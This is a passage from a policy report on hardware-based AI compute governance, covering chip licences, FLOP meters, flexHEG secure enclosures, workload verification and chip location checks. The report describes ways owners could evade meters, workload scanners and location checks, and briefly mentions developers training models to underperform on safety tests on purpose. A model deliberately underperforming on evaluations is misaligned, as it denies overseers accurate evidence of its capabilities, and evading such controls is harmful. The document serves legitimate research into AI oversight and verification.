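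It is also a weak precedent because Intel was selling extra features to willing customers, and the rest of the processor worked without them. Intel seems to have abandoned the product, too. *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that Intel archived the public code repository in November 2025 and removed most of the documentation, and that customers resented paying again for circuits they already owned. The newer Xeon 6 processors don't have it, according to HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*, though Ansari was still describing it as commercially viable in April 2026. Its failure suggests that manufacturers would need a legal requirement, or access to otherwise closed markets, before they tried licensing again, but it doesn't show that licensing is technically impractical.

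### What a meter can count

A licence has to state its allowance in some unit, and each candidate unit measures only part of what the chip does. The first two columns below follow a list that O'Gara and colleagues adapted from RAND's working paper.

| Quantity | What it indicates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles | How long the chip has been running | Can count idle time as work |
| Floating-point operations | High-accuracy matrix arithmetic | Misses integer arithmetic |
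| Integer operations | High-speed matrix arithmetic | Misses floating-point arithmetic |
| Memory traffic | Movement of weights, data and intermediate results | Varies with how well a program reuses data |
| Traffic between chips | Training or inference spread over several chips | Misses work done within one chip |
| Energy | How heavily the owner is using the chip | Newer chips do more with the same energy |

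Petrie chose clock cycles for the firmware design because every AI chip can count them and they approximate time, which is easy to write into a regulation. A chip may also have several clocks, and comparing them could reveal tampering. Cycles are adequate for switching a chip on or off, but they are a poor measure of FLOP. An H100 can do about twice as many operations per cycle on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so an owner could get about twice the FLOP from the same licence by lowering the precision.

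Any usage meter must keep its count when the chip loses power. Flash memory keeps its contents but is slow to write and wears out, so the chip can't update it after every operation. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the count every hour or so. With this measure alone, an owner could cut the power after 59 minutes and that use would go uncounted. To prevent this, a capacitor could supply enough energy to save the final count, or the chip could round the count up whenever it restarts.

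Ansari compares three ways of building the meter. The cheapest is to adapt the chip's existing performance counters, which on an H100 cover FLOP, memory access, link traffic and power. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a hostile owner, since firmware can access the counters. Petrie's security blocks are much harder to defeat all at once, though they are exposed across the whole surface of the chip. They are also an awkward way to count FLOP, because they count the data they route, and someone would have to convert that into a number of arithmetic operations. The guarantee processor in a flexHEG could count FLOP properly from inside a secure enclosure. But it is a single point of failure, and nobody has established how much it would slow the chip by handling all incoming and outgoing traffic.

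Ansari recommends adapted counters for domestic rules, where data-centre operators mostly cooperate, and enclosed guarantee processors for agreements between rival states. This division is sensible, but the guarantee processors are a long way off. Ansari judges that on-chip metering still needs research and cites an assessment that found no working prototypes. Another estimate in the same review is that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take four more years before enough chips have the mechanism.

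### What a per-chip allowance limits

The data centre in the earlier example uses 100,000 H100s for a run of 10^26 FLOP. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, the run takes about 29 days and each chip contributes 10^21 FLOP. A licence that allows 10^20 FLOP would last about 2.9 days, so each chip would need ten licences to complete the run.

The authority would have to issue about 35,000 licences a day to this one data centre, so renewal would be almost entirely automatic. If it discovered a forbidden training run and stopped renewing licences, the chips could still do up to 10^25 FLOP on their current ones, assuming the owner had not stockpiled others. With the 18-day licences that a shortage of fuse bits might require, they could do up to 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP, well over half of the run.

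If *N* chips each have an allowance of *a* FLOP, they can do at most *N* × *a* FLOP altogether, but the meters don't limit how much of that goes into one model. In this example, with 10^21 FLOP per chip, the owner could train a single model with 10^26 FLOP or a hundred models with 10^24 FLOP each, and every meter would show the same reading in both cases.

An authority that wanted to keep every training run below 10^25 FLOP could, in theory, give each of the 100,000 chips a lifetime allowance of 10^20 FLOP, but the chips would then be useless after 2.9 days of work. Even then, the owner could exceed the limit by buying more chips or pooling them with someone else's. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that a developer could evade their own proposed FLOP caps by splitting a large run into pieces that each stay under the cap. Only receipts passed from chip to chip would show the total compute used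 for one model.

Limiting how many chips an owner may link would restrict single runs more directly, because training the largest models has normally required very fast connections. O'Gara and colleagues describe fixed groups of chips, or pods, with fast links inside and slow links to the outside. They also describe an adjustable version in which each chip checks the identity of its neighbours and refuses to connect to more than a set number. Ansari mentions a proposal, from a US government request for comment, to keep traffic outside a pod below 1 gigabyte per second. Such a limit would restrict the speed of training but not the total computation. At the speed assumed above, a pod of 1,000 chips would still reach 10^25 FLOP in about 290 days. An owner might also need to compromise only a few chips to pass results between pods, whereas evading licences means tampering with every chip. Above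 all, training now needs much less communication. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite research from Google DeepMind that achieved comparable results with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, and they call the long-term value of link limits "increasingly questionable". Link limits may be more useful for exempting people from other rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip could run without a licence if it can confirm that it belongs to a small, isolated cluster.

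### Operation counts as a proxy for risk

Even a perfect count of the FLOP used to develop a model would be only a rough guide to what the model can do. This is the main criticism of compute limits, and it applies whether the count comes from a secure meter or a developer's report. Ansari summarises four loopholes that Pistillo and Villalobos found in compute thresholds: fine-tuning, reusing what a larger model has learned, enlarging a model after its initial training, and using more compute when the model runs.

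Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually with a small fraction of the original computing. A rule that counts from zero for each run would miss nearly all the computing that made the model capable. A developer could exploit the same gap by training a small model below the threshold and then adding weights to it. Carrying the earlier total forward could close much of this gap, but if someone downloads a model that its developer trained on ordinary chips, there may be no trustworthy total to carry forward.

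Distillation is harder to deal with. A small model, the student, learns from the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. If a student with 10 billion weights learns from a trillion tokens of the teacher's text, its training takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, which 100 of the chips in the example above could do in about 17 days. If the teacher has 500 billion weights, producing the text takes another 10^24 FLOP. The total is about a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one, even if training the teacher took 10^26 FLOP. The student won't match the teacher at everything, but the count doesn't show how close it comes.

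The fourth loophole affects thresholds in law more than meters on chips. A developer can improve a model's performance by having it work longer on each answer, which adds nothing to the total computing used in training. A chip's meter would count this extra computing, so the owner would use up licences faster. But the meter couldn't distinguish one model working for a long time on a dangerous problem from the same model answering thousands of routine questions.

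Training across several sites makes it difficult to find all the chips that contributed, especially if they have different owners or are in different countries. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small beside the largest ones, so they don't show that anyone can train the largest in the same way, but together with the DeepMind result they make the trend towards distributed training clear. Every chip would still count its own work, so O'Gara and colleagues expect distributed training to do less damage to licences than to link limits and checks on workloads.

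Al Ramiah and colleagues defend operation counts as a practical, if indirect, measure because a regulator can count FLOP objectively and act before a dangerous ability appears. Direct tests of a model can miss dangers that nobody has thought of, and they require a model that already exists. Because algorithms improve, the researchers would let regulators revise thresholds quickly, lowering the limit if a model matched the best previous performance on a broad set of tests with less computing.

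This handles gradual improvements in efficiency well, but it creates a conflict over which way to move the threshold. Ansari notes that the computing used for leading models has doubled about every six months, and that other researchers have recommended raising the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP. Raising it keeps the rule focused on the few largest developers, but keeping the rule focused on a constant level of ability means lowering the threshold as efficiency improves. Lower limits would gradually bring in universities, small companies and people doing unrelated work on the same chips. They would also do little about distillation, because a limit low enough to catch the student in the example would also catch many harmless models.

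Licences have an advantage over fixed caps here because the authority can consider other evidence before renewing them. Petrie and colleagues suggest making licences for very large training runs conditional on an audit of the developer, so the FLOP count would determine when the developer needs approval and the audit would examine the risk. The audit could consider whether the developer was distilling a more powerful model, which no meter would reveal. But an auditor can't repeat this work every 2.9 days, so most renewals would still be automatic, and the authority would depend on inspections or tip-offs to know when to refuse one.

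## Engineering designs for certifying a workload

A usage meter can record how much work a chip did, but not which model the work went into. The flexHEG design is meant to supply that information by having a guarantee processor monitor the AI chip from inside a secure enclosure. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how engineers might build it. The study is theoretical, so most of the figures below are estimates.

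### The Interlock

A guarantee processor can certify only what it can measure reliably. It could read the AI chip's memory or performance counters, but those readings come from a complicated, proprietary chip that the owner may have altered. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose the Interlock, a component on the only path by which data and instructions reach the AI chip. The guarantee processor can inspect or block everything on that path without relying on the chip's internal workings. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) had already described a version that would stop the chip from executing any instruction the guarantee processor had not marked as permitted.

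The closer the Interlock sits to the chip, the more data it has to handle. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes (GB) per second with its own memory, up to 900 over NVLink, the fast connection between neighbouring chips, and 128 over the slower connection that leads to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting this traffic would take computing power equal to about 11% of the chip's own for memory, 3% for NVLink and 0.5% for the slower connection.

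Petrie and Aarne favour the slowest of these connections, where the Interlock could replace the network interface controller (NIC), the card that links a server to the rest of the data centre. NICs often have encryption hardware and programmable processors already, and companies other than the chip's designer can make them. However, traffic that stays on NVLink bypasses the NIC, so the 72 chips in a rack of Nvidia's NVL72 system can exchange data without using one. The NIC could read the chips' memory directly, but Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker might fake those readings.

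This gap may be tolerable if the limits apply only to the largest training runs. If each of the 72 chips did 10^15 useful FLOP per second, the rack would need more than four years to reach 10^25 FLOP. Anyone training at that scale in a reasonable time has to send data between racks, where the NICs can monitor it.

The Interlock also encrypts data leaving the enclosure, which lets the guarantee processor control which chips can work together. Before a job starts, the owner declares which chips will exchange data. Each guarantee processor looks up its partners' public keys, creates a random session key and sends it to them encrypted, so chips that are not on the list can't read the data. To save time, each chip uses one session key for all its partners, but this means an attacker who breaks into one device could read or forge messages from every chip whose key that device holds.

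The guarantee processor can be fairly small. Petrie and Aarne would like it to match one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, so that it could re-compute a sample of the chip's work. They would publish its design and compare that design with scans of randomly chosen processors. Another option is to install three processors from different manufacturers and use the result that at least two of them produce. A set number of authorised parties would have to sign any update to the rules.

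### The enclosure

The secure enclosure must stop the owner from bypassing the Interlock. One design embeds a fine conducting mesh in the walls and continuously measures its electrical properties, which change if someone drills through it. A battery keeps the sensors running when the chip has no power. If the sensors detect an intrusion, the enclosure can erase its keys, discharge capacitors into the chip to burn out critical circuits, or ignite a small amount of nanothermite, a reactive material, on the chip's surface. Another method derives the secret key from the enclosure's physical properties, so breaking in destroys the key.

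Companies already sell small cryptographic processors with this kind of protection. Petrie and Aarne found four devices, made by IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under the American FIPS 140 standard, and they found no public record of anyone breaking them. They still think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate.

AI chips are also harder to enclose. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure or carry heat across its wall. Enclosures also make repairs harder. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days and traced 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware faults. An enclosure around a whole rack would be quicker to design than one around each chip, but technicians would need to open it more often, and an attacker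 who got through it would reach every chip inside.

### Four ways to check a workload

Once the guarantee processor has reliable data, someone has to decide whether the workload follows the rules. Petrie and Aarne describe four methods, which differ in how much the developer must reveal and how close the result comes to a formal proof.

The simplest design keeps logs for an auditor. The guarantee processor copies the chip's memory at random moments and stores a hash of each copy, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. During an audit, the developer hands over the full copies, along with the code and data that produced each copy from the previous one. The auditor checks that the hashes match and reruns some of the computation between copies. This gives good evidence of what the chip did, but it exposes the developer's weights, data and methods to the auditor. To limit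 the exposure, the logs could stay sealed unless there is an accident, or regulators could receive them after a delay. Even with full access, skilled engineers might need a long time to notice that a developer had disguised a forbidden workload.

An audit is far from a formal proof because it covers only a sample of past work and does not restrict what the chip does next. If 1% of the logged steps were false and the auditor re-computed 300 at random, the auditor would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false step. Re-computation is also inexact because different hardware can round numbers differently. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a protocol for customers who want to check a company's training or inference. The company divides the work into blocks and hashes the data at their boundaries, and the customer re-computes chosen blocks in trusted execution environments.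 The hashes must match exactly, but the customer accepts small numerical differences in the results. The checks can run in parallel because each block depends only on the data at its boundaries.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related design without the guarantee processor, in which taps on every cable between a cluster and the outside world hash everything that passes. An auditor can later demand the original data and have it checked in a facility that keeps it private. Passive splitters copy the light in the optical fibres, so rival states would not have to agree on a processor that both trust. A separate gateway removes hidden signals, such as messages encoded in the timing of packets. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.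 The design would not stop a forbidden workload, and someone could still carry the results out on a disk.

Automatic scanning requires much less from the developer, who doesn't have to change the program or show it to anyone. Software on the guarantee processor estimates what kind of work is running from power use, memory use, the number of chips involved and the traffic between them. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a language model running locally could check the logs for more elaborate deception.

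Scanning is the furthest of the four from a formal proof, because it recognises patterns that usually accompany a kind of work. It will sometimes flag lawful jobs, and the developer may then have to reveal the program to clear them. An owner who has a copy of the scanner can also keep adjusting a forbidden job until it passes. Keeping the scanner secret would help, but states are unlikely to trust a secret rule and would probably steal it. A better deterrent is to save the logs and scan them again with later versions, since a cheat can't know what those will detect. Scanning requires examples of both honest and disguised work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites a set of electrical measurements from Nvidia H200 chips that includes training hidden inside jobs declared as serving.

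With compute graph declaration, the developer tells the guarantee processor which operations the chips will perform. A compute graph is a record of all the operations and the data passing between them. A static graph covers the whole job in advance, so the processor can check it against the rules before anything runs. This works for jobs with a fixed sequence of steps, but not for mixtures of experts, where the data determine which part of the network runs next. For these, the developer declares each operation as it happens. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent the processor from checking this record, because the record contains only the operations that the chips performed.

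A static graph can support a real proof of how many operations a workload takes. Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices takes about 1.1 × 10^12 FLOP whatever numbers they contain, so adding up the operations gives a total that holds for every input. But the proof covers only the declared graph, and someone still has to show that the chip followed it. Petrie and Aarne would have the guarantee processor re-compute random portions of the results, which again gives only statistical confidence. If the processor checks the graph locally, it can report that the job complied and nothing else. Petrie and Aarne consider the dynamic version the most valuable of the four methods to develop, though it needs the most research.

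The graph may also be too large to store. Petrie and Aarne assume that each chip runs ten kernels (small programs that each perform one operation) per second, and that describing each kernel takes one kilobyte. A cluster of 100,000 chips would then add 1 GB to the graph every second, or about 2.6 million GB a month. Guarantee processors would have to divide the graph among themselves and summarise it as it grew.

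The last method is to make the chips accessible only through a restricted programming framework. The framework could leave out the commands that a forbidden job would need, or require developers to state the size of a model before training it. Developers would reveal very little, but would have to rewrite their programs and give up some techniques. This method could come closest to a formal proof, since a proof that no program written in the framework could break a certain rule would cover every later program too. But Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting existing tools such as PyTorch, which wasn't designed to resist attack, so a flaw in the framework could let forbidden work through.

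### A proof about the gate

Formal proof may be more useful for the hardware that does the checking than for the workloads. In *WADJET*, El-Hadedy (2026) built a small gate in an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Software normally controls the accelerator in such a system by writing settings, such as data addresses and matrix sizes. If an attacker changes one setting, the accelerator runs the altered job.

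With the gate in place, a separate authority encrypts the complete list of 12 settings and a sequence number. The gate checks the whole list before writing the settings itself. Like the chips in Petrie's firmware design, it rejects any sequence number that is not higher than the last. El-Hadedy proved that the circuit for releasing jobs works correctly for all inputs. In a test with a language model, the gate let through all 21,000 approved jobs and blocked all 14,700 that El-Hadedy had altered or sent twice. The gate added about ten microseconds to each start.

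The proof does not establish whether a job is harmless, since the gate will release anything the authority has approved. El-Hadedy also assumes that a trusted party controls the gate's key and configuration, and does not consider physical attacks, so the gate could not yet restrain an owner with the tools to tamper with the hardware.

Approving each job separately would also be hard in a large data centre. One pass through the test model takes 210 jobs, which suggests that Petrie and Aarne's figure of ten kernels a second per chip may be too low for large models. Even at that rate, an authority would have to approve a million jobs a second for 100,000 chips. Approving a whole graph at once would be more practical.

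### Counting FLOP across many chips

The most fully worked example in the flexHEG study is a count of the FLOP behind a model trained on many chips. It doesn't need the whole compute graph. Each Interlock keeps a log listing every chip that could have influenced its data and how much work that chip had done:

1. The owner turns each chip off and on again, which clears its memory.
2. Each Interlock creates a new session number for its chip and sets the chip's count to zero.
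3. Whenever a chip sends data to another, its Interlock attaches the entire log.
4. The receiving Interlock adds any session numbers it doesn't have. If a number is already in its log, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

A single running total would count some work twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back with a total of 3,000. If chip A adds this to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the chips have done only 3,000. Separate counts avoid the error:

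| Event | Chip A's log | Chip B's log |
|---|---|---|
| A does 2,000 FLOP | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 0 |
| B does 1,000 FLOP | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

Keeping the higher count works because a chip's count never goes down during a session, so the higher count is the more recent one and already includes the lower.

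The log is small. Each source needs 16 bytes for a session number and 12 for a count, so a million sources need about 30 megabytes, which would add 3% to a 1 GB transfer. The full compute graph would grow by 1 GB every second with only a tenth as many chips. The log is much smaller because it records only how much work each chip did.

This method gives an upper limit on the work behind a model, since it includes everything that could have influenced the result. If a chip spent a week serving customers and then joined a training run without a restart, the run's total would include that week, so owners would need to restart chips between unrelated jobs. The method can also miss work that never led to a message. If ten chips try to solve a problem and only the successful one sends its answer, the log leaves out the other nine, even though their attempts made success more likely. Petrie and Aarne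 mention failed attempts to generate training examples as one such case.

A bigger weakness is that Petrie and Aarne assume the Interlock already has a count of the FLOP its chip has done. They suggest the count could come from performance counters, kernel code or power use, so it is only as reliable as those sources.

### Data from outside the system

A developer could evade the FLOP count by taking a half-trained model out of the system and bringing it back as "data", because the FLOP already used to train it would not be counted. Petrie and Aarne propose two defences. The Interlock could log a hash of all incoming data, and an auditor could later confirm, perhaps by checking samples, that people had produced the data with that hash. Or the system could accept only data that had existed for some time, as shown by a hash recorded earlier by an auditor or on a public blockchain. Small amounts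 of data could enter freely as long as the log tracked the total.

Petrie and Aarne give the example of a system that halts every workload at 10^26 FLOP and delays outside data by three months. A developer would need ten runs, each continuing from the last, to reach 10^27 FLOP. The nine gaps between runs would add up to 27 months of waiting. Petrie and Aarne say the process would take at least 30 months, which would be right if the first run also had to wait, but it need not if it starts from random weights and old data. At 29 days each, as in the earlier example with 100,000 H100s, the runs themselves would bring the total to about three years.

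The rule therefore slows a developer down substantially but sets no final limit. If the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, they would be about 23 times as large after 27 months, while a developer evading the rule would reach only ten times the limit. The drawback is that honest developers could not train on recent data in bulk without an auditor's approval. A delay of seconds might be enough to stop a developer from splitting one run between clusters, since training in parallel requires frequent exchanges.

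### Claims about what an owner did not do

A receipt can show that a chip did a certain job, but a treaty might require a state to show that it did not train a model above some limit. Petrie and colleagues propose compute accounting, a term they take from forthcoming work by Mauricio Baker and others. The owner presents receipts for everything the chips did, including time spent idle. If the receipts add up to the full capacity of the data centre and none belongs to a forbidden run, the chips had no capacity left for one. The verifier needs to see only the conclusion, for instance that a company used its chips for no AI work in a given month.

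The result depends on how much capacity the verifier leaves unexplained. The 100,000 H100s in the earlier example can do about 10^26 FLOP in a month. If the verifier accepted receipts that fell 5% short, the owner could hide 5 × 10^24 FLOP each month, or 6 × 10^25 in a year. That is less than the Californian threshold but six times the European one. Estimating FLOP from running time would create another gap. An owner whose chips run at 40% of peak speed could claim they run at only 30%, and use the remaining quarter of their output for something else.

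Compute accounting also covers only the chips that the verifier knows about. A state with a secret data centre could provide complete and accurate receipts for all its other data centres. Petrie and colleagues would therefore want international monitoring of chip factories and a register of powerful chips.

### Private tests and controlled deployment

Many safety questions are about how a model behaves, which may not be clear from a record of its training. With a flexHEG, an evaluator could test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions. Each side would encrypt its material and send it to the device. The device would run the test and release only the result, signed together with a hash of the model so that the developer could not substitute a weaker model. Petrie and colleagues report that others have already prototyped this kind of private testing with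 existing trusted execution environments.

The guarantee processor could also require a test at regular intervals during training, and block further training if the model scored above an agreed limit. This would confirm that the test took place and what the score was. However, a developer might train a model to do badly on the test on purpose. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem. Keeping the questions secret makes it harder to prepare a model for a particular test, but doesn't solve the general problem.

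Controlled deployment would keep a model's safeguards in place after training. The guarantee processor encrypts the weights so that only certain other flexHEG devices can decrypt them, and those devices run the model only with its safeguards active. A company could then install its model in a country it doesn't fully trust. Users there would have private access to the model but could not copy the weights or remove the safeguards. This could help prevent misuse even though a chip can't detect a user's intent, but it would still depend on how well the safeguards worked.

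It also requires stronger physical security than a compute limit does, because the weights could leak from a single chip, while an attacker would have to defeat the protection on thousands of chips to break a limit on large training runs. If developers may take weights out of the system unencrypted, others could train them further or combine several models. Petrie and colleagues doubt that this would add more capability than a tenfold increase in training compute, and suggest setting the limits for release low enough to allow for that gain.

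### The original plan for rules without reporting

The first flexHEG proposals were more ambitious. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) described chips that would check compliance with agreed rules themselves, without a central register of chips, location tracking or human inspections. Tampering would destroy the chip. In Dalrymple's original vision, the rules would also restrict future rules, so that no later update could force chips to report on their owners. Governments could trust that every chip obeyed the rules without knowing who owned it or where it was.

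By April 2025, Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, had concluded that key parts of this plan were probably infeasible for the first versions. People rather than chips would have to judge a user's intent or a vaguely defined safety property, so owners would need to share some information with them. Nobody could justify fully trusting the hardware until it had been widely used, so early versions would need occasional inspections. Inspectors would need a register of where the chips were.

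Restricting future updates would also be difficult. The designers would need a formal language for defining terms such as "backdoor" and "phoning home", and a layer of unchangeable firmware to enforce those definitions. Any mistake in that layer would be permanent. States might also see binding rules on their chips as a violation of sovereignty, and those with the power to make rules might refuse to limit themselves. Petrie and colleagues concluded that the best way to protect owners' privacy was to use flexHEGs only for verification, perhaps with voluntary commitments, and not to force updates.

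Dalrymple (2025) argued for the fuller version in *flexHEG*, a talk given that February. This version divides control of the chip between its owner and a governing authority. The owner should be able to trust that nobody can secretly read or alter the data, whatever updates arrive later. The authority should be able to stop certain computations whatever the owner does, but only under published policies. The chip could receive new rules about every ten minutes through a one-way connection, so even an isolated data centre could take part without sending anything out.

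For software, Dalrymple relies on formal verification, citing HACMS, a programme that the American defence research agency DARPA ran from 2013 to 2017, as evidence that engineers can write programs with no exploitable bugs. Dalrymple predicts in the talk that AI will make this much cheaper, but is less certain about physical attacks. Dalrymple argues that any signal leaving a chip has to cross the surface around it and weakens with distance, so it should be possible to list every route and mask each with noise. This makes a secure enclosure plausible in principle, but does not show what it would cost to build one that a state could not open.

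Better software and enclosures would not resolve the objection about vague rules. Dalrymple's examples partly avoid it by using conditions that a chip might be able to check. One rule would require safety tests for any computation that is above a certain size or trains on biological sequences. Another would create 50,000 tradable permits for running advanced AI agents worldwide.

The ten-minute updates look harder to reconcile with the rest of the plan. An owner could block the broadcast to avoid a new rule. Chips could be made to stop whenever they missed an update, but then a short failure of the broadcasting system could halt them everywhere. The three-month interval that Petrie and colleagues suggest avoids such shutdowns, but is too slow for the emergencies Dalrymple has in mind.

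### How long it would take

Petrie and Aarne estimate that, once manufacturers start work, chips with built-in protections would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace unprotected ones in the most advanced AI development. They allow one to four years to change all the leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the older chips to stop being useful at the frontier. If manufacturers had started in December 2026, the replacement would finish between August 2030 and late 2034, well after the 2027 deployment that Petrie and Aarne set as a goal.

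*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that older chips would continue to run for years after that point with few or no guarantees. They might be too slow for the largest training runs, but they could still serve existing models or train smaller ones.

Adding parts to existing chips could be quicker. Petrie and Aarne think a third-party project could deploy a system in two to four years if the system proves easy to integrate. Their estimates for its components total roughly 50 to 90 person-years, and they put the budget at $10 million to $100 million. Funding has so far been smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) recommended $4.1 million in grants, the largest of which was $1.2 million for the engineering company Amodo Design. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms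 (HEMs)* offers another $2 million to $10 million for designs and prototypes, including location checks and bandwidth limiters.

The goal in the 2024 memo was to have convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. One early prototype measures a chip's power use, which is enough for simple scanning but far from a complete Interlock. The systems described in 2026 also cover only parts of the design. El-Hadedy's gate controls which jobs start, and the network taps of Cankaya and colleagues would record what enters and leaves a cluster.

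Trusted execution environments have advanced further because companies want them for their own security. In early 2025, Nvidia's version for AI chips worked only within a single server. *EnclaveX* (2026) lists support in the H100 and H200 and in the newer GB100 and GB200. These chips could sign training records before flexHEGs are available. But their physical protection is still limited, and Petrie and Aarne point out that an owner can run other software that keeps no records.

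## Tests and cost studies of locating chips

A location check needs far less new hardware than a system that certifies workloads because, as Petrie and colleagues point out, the chip only has to attest reliably to its identity. Advanced AI chips can already do this, so researchers have tested parts of the method on real chips and estimated what a worldwide system would cost.

### From delay to distance

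The method begins with a landmark, a trusted server at a known place, which sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature and notes how long the exchange took. Because the number is new each time, the owner can't prepare an answer in advance. The signal covers the distance twice, so:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

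Light travels at about 200,000 km per second in optical fibre and 300,000 in a vacuum. A round trip of 10 milliseconds (ms) means the chip is at most about 1,000 km away if the signal went through fibre, and at most 1,500 km away by any route.

One reply places the chip inside a circle around the landmark, and more landmarks narrow the area. Suppose two landmarks are 1,200 km apart and receive the chip's replies after 8 ms and 6 ms. At the fibre speed, the chip is within 800 km of one and 600 km of the other. The chip must be where the circles overlap, a lens-shaped area 200 km wide and about 710 km long. A third landmark off to one side could cut off part of the lens.

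An owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive before light could have carried it, so tampering can only enlarge the circle within which the chip could be. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, call round-trip time one-sided evidence, because a fast reply shows that a chip is near the landmark but a slow one doesn't show that it is far away. Adding delay therefore can't make a smuggled chip in Beijing appear to be in Singapore, though a poor connection can leave a customer in Singapore unable to show that their chip isn't in Beijing.

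This protection is complete only if the landmark uses the speed of light in a vacuum. A regulator might prefer to assume typical internet speeds, which are slower and give smaller circles. If it assumes 100,000 km per second, it will calculate that a 20 ms reply came from at most 1,000 km away, but an owner with a private, uncongested fibre line could send the same reply from almost 2,000 km away.

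Using the speed of light in a vacuum has the opposite drawback, because real traffic is much slower. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), an early study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, gives the example of a packet from Moscow to New York that might pass through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki and travel 11,050 km instead of 7,500 km. After some experiments with real landmarks, Brass and Aarne expected that chips fairly close to a landmark would often, perhaps more than half the time, reply too slowly to confirm that they were nearby. *AI Compute Governance*, a forum post that works through several exercises with the method, also identifies frequent false positives as a problem.

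The closer a landmark is to the nearest forbidden place, the faster the reply must be. Seoul is about 600 km from Qingdao in China, so a landmark in Seoul can rule out Qingdao only if the reply takes less than 4 ms, assuming signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian city of Kaliningrad, so the limit for a landmark in Gdansk is 0.67 ms.

### Early estimates of precision and cost

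Timing is the least precise of the three methods that Brass and Aarne compare. GPS can locate a device to within 3 to 100 metres, and nearby phone masts and Wi-Fi networks to within 50 to 500 metres. Timing is typically accurate to within 10 to 1,000 km, although recent algorithms have brought the median error below 10 km where landmarks are plentiful.

Brass and Aarne still prefer timing to GPS and network-based methods because the other two are easy to fool. Researchers have faked GPS signals with about $200 of equipment, and someone else deceived a network-based system for less than $120. GPS reception is also poor inside data centres. Brass and Aarne would accept these two methods for companies that have little to gain from cheating and much to lose if caught, but not for smugglers. They expect timing to deter most adversaries, though not the most technically advanced.

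They estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Later figures are higher. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) use the same range for the landmarks alone in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, and budget up to another $1 million for the firmware. At $25,000 a year each, the original $1 million would pay for only ten landmarks for four years.

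Even the higher figure, $12.5 million a year, is small for the industry. Spread over a million chips, it comes to $12.50 per chip, and each chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars. None of these estimates includes the cost of the staff needed to investigate suspicious results.

### Comparing timing with inspections

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University, is a more sceptical study of whether location checks would help enforce American export controls. It covers physical inspections, inspections by mail or video, inventory software, and geolocation by GPS, network data or timing. It assesses each method on whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

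Only physical inspections and timing met all four criteria. In an interview with Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Feldgoise explained that the others all fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. Avellar and Grunewald rated several of the same methods for their effectiveness and mostly came to similar conclusions:

| Method | Meets CSET's four criteria? | Effectiveness according to Avellar and Grunewald |
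|---|---|---|
| Signal timing | Yes | High |
| Physical inspection | Yes | High |
| Sending chosen chips to an inspector | No | High |
| Video inspection | No | Medium |

The two studies disagree about having owners send in chips. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency that enforces export controls, pick serial numbers at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby embassy or trade office. If a buyer had diverted a tenth of its chips, 30 such requests would have about a 96% chance of including at least one diverted chip. The disruption would be small, since data centres already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one fleet of 1,056 GPUs.

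CSET's doubts about security seem justified here. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner could move a serial number to another chip or send a replica. An owner could also fly a chip from Shenzhen to Singapore well within 48 hours. They would require owners to use an established courier, which makes such a trip harder to hide. For physical inspections, they suggest that a sample of chips sign a message while switched on, since serial numbers are easier to forge. The same test at the embassy would expose most replicas, but not a genuine chip that had just arrived from the wrong country.

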